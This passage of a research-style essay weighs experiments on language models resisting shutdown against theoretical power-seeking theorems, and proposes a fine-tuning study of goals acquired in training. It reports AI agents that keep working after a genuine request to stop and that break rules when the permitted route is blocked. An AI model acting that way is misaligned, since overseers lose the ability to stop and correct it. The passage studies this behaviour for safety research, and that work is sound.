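If imitation explains some of this behaviour, the argument from human motives becomes stronger for language models. LeCun and Zador said that machines have no survival instinct because they didn't evolve, but language models learn from the writing of people, who did. The similarity to people would then be one of the causes of the behaviour, and researchers could measure its effect by changing the training text. Hesse asked for this kind of causal link in a good analogy. The stronger argument would apply only to systems trained on human writing, not to an agent trained only on mazes.

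### What the results can do for the theorems

Experiments can test whether real systems meet a theorem's conditions, and so far we have learned most from them about retargetability. Turner and Tadepalli suggested that more useful algorithms would also be more retargetable. This raised the question of whether a system could take on many jobs and still accept shutdown every time. With the signature check, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply with shutdown in at most 0.3% of tests in each of the three sets of software tasks. So a system can be useful for many jobs without readily resisting shutdown, at least when its goals come from the prompt.

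The experiments don't show how to weight different reward functions, so they can't turn "most reward functions" into a probability. Turner and colleagues proved a claim about every way of rearranging a reward function, while the shutdown tests sample jobs that people give to software agents. Even if every model had resisted shutdown in every test, the results would cover only jobs of this kind.

The practical concern doesn't depend on the theorems. Some agents keep working after a genuine request to stop, and some break rules when the permitted route is blocked. Researchers can count these cases and try to prevent them without deciding whether most goals would favour seeking power. To predict that future systems will do the same, they have to assume those systems will resemble current ones. That is also an argument from analogy, but it compares trained systems with other trained systems,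 and researchers can check it on each new model.

We would learn more about the theorems from an experiment on goals acquired in training. In the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results, one commenter proposed making shutdown conflict with a drive that comes from fine-tuning instead of the prompt, and a member of the team expected stronger resistance in that case. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of a model towards widely different goals, including some that shutdown would serve, and then ask each copy to shut down when it had no task to finish. They could repeat the experiment with models trained on different texts about AI. If most copies resisted, those with goals served by shutdown complied, and the texts made no difference, option-keeping would explain the results much better than task persistence or imitation.
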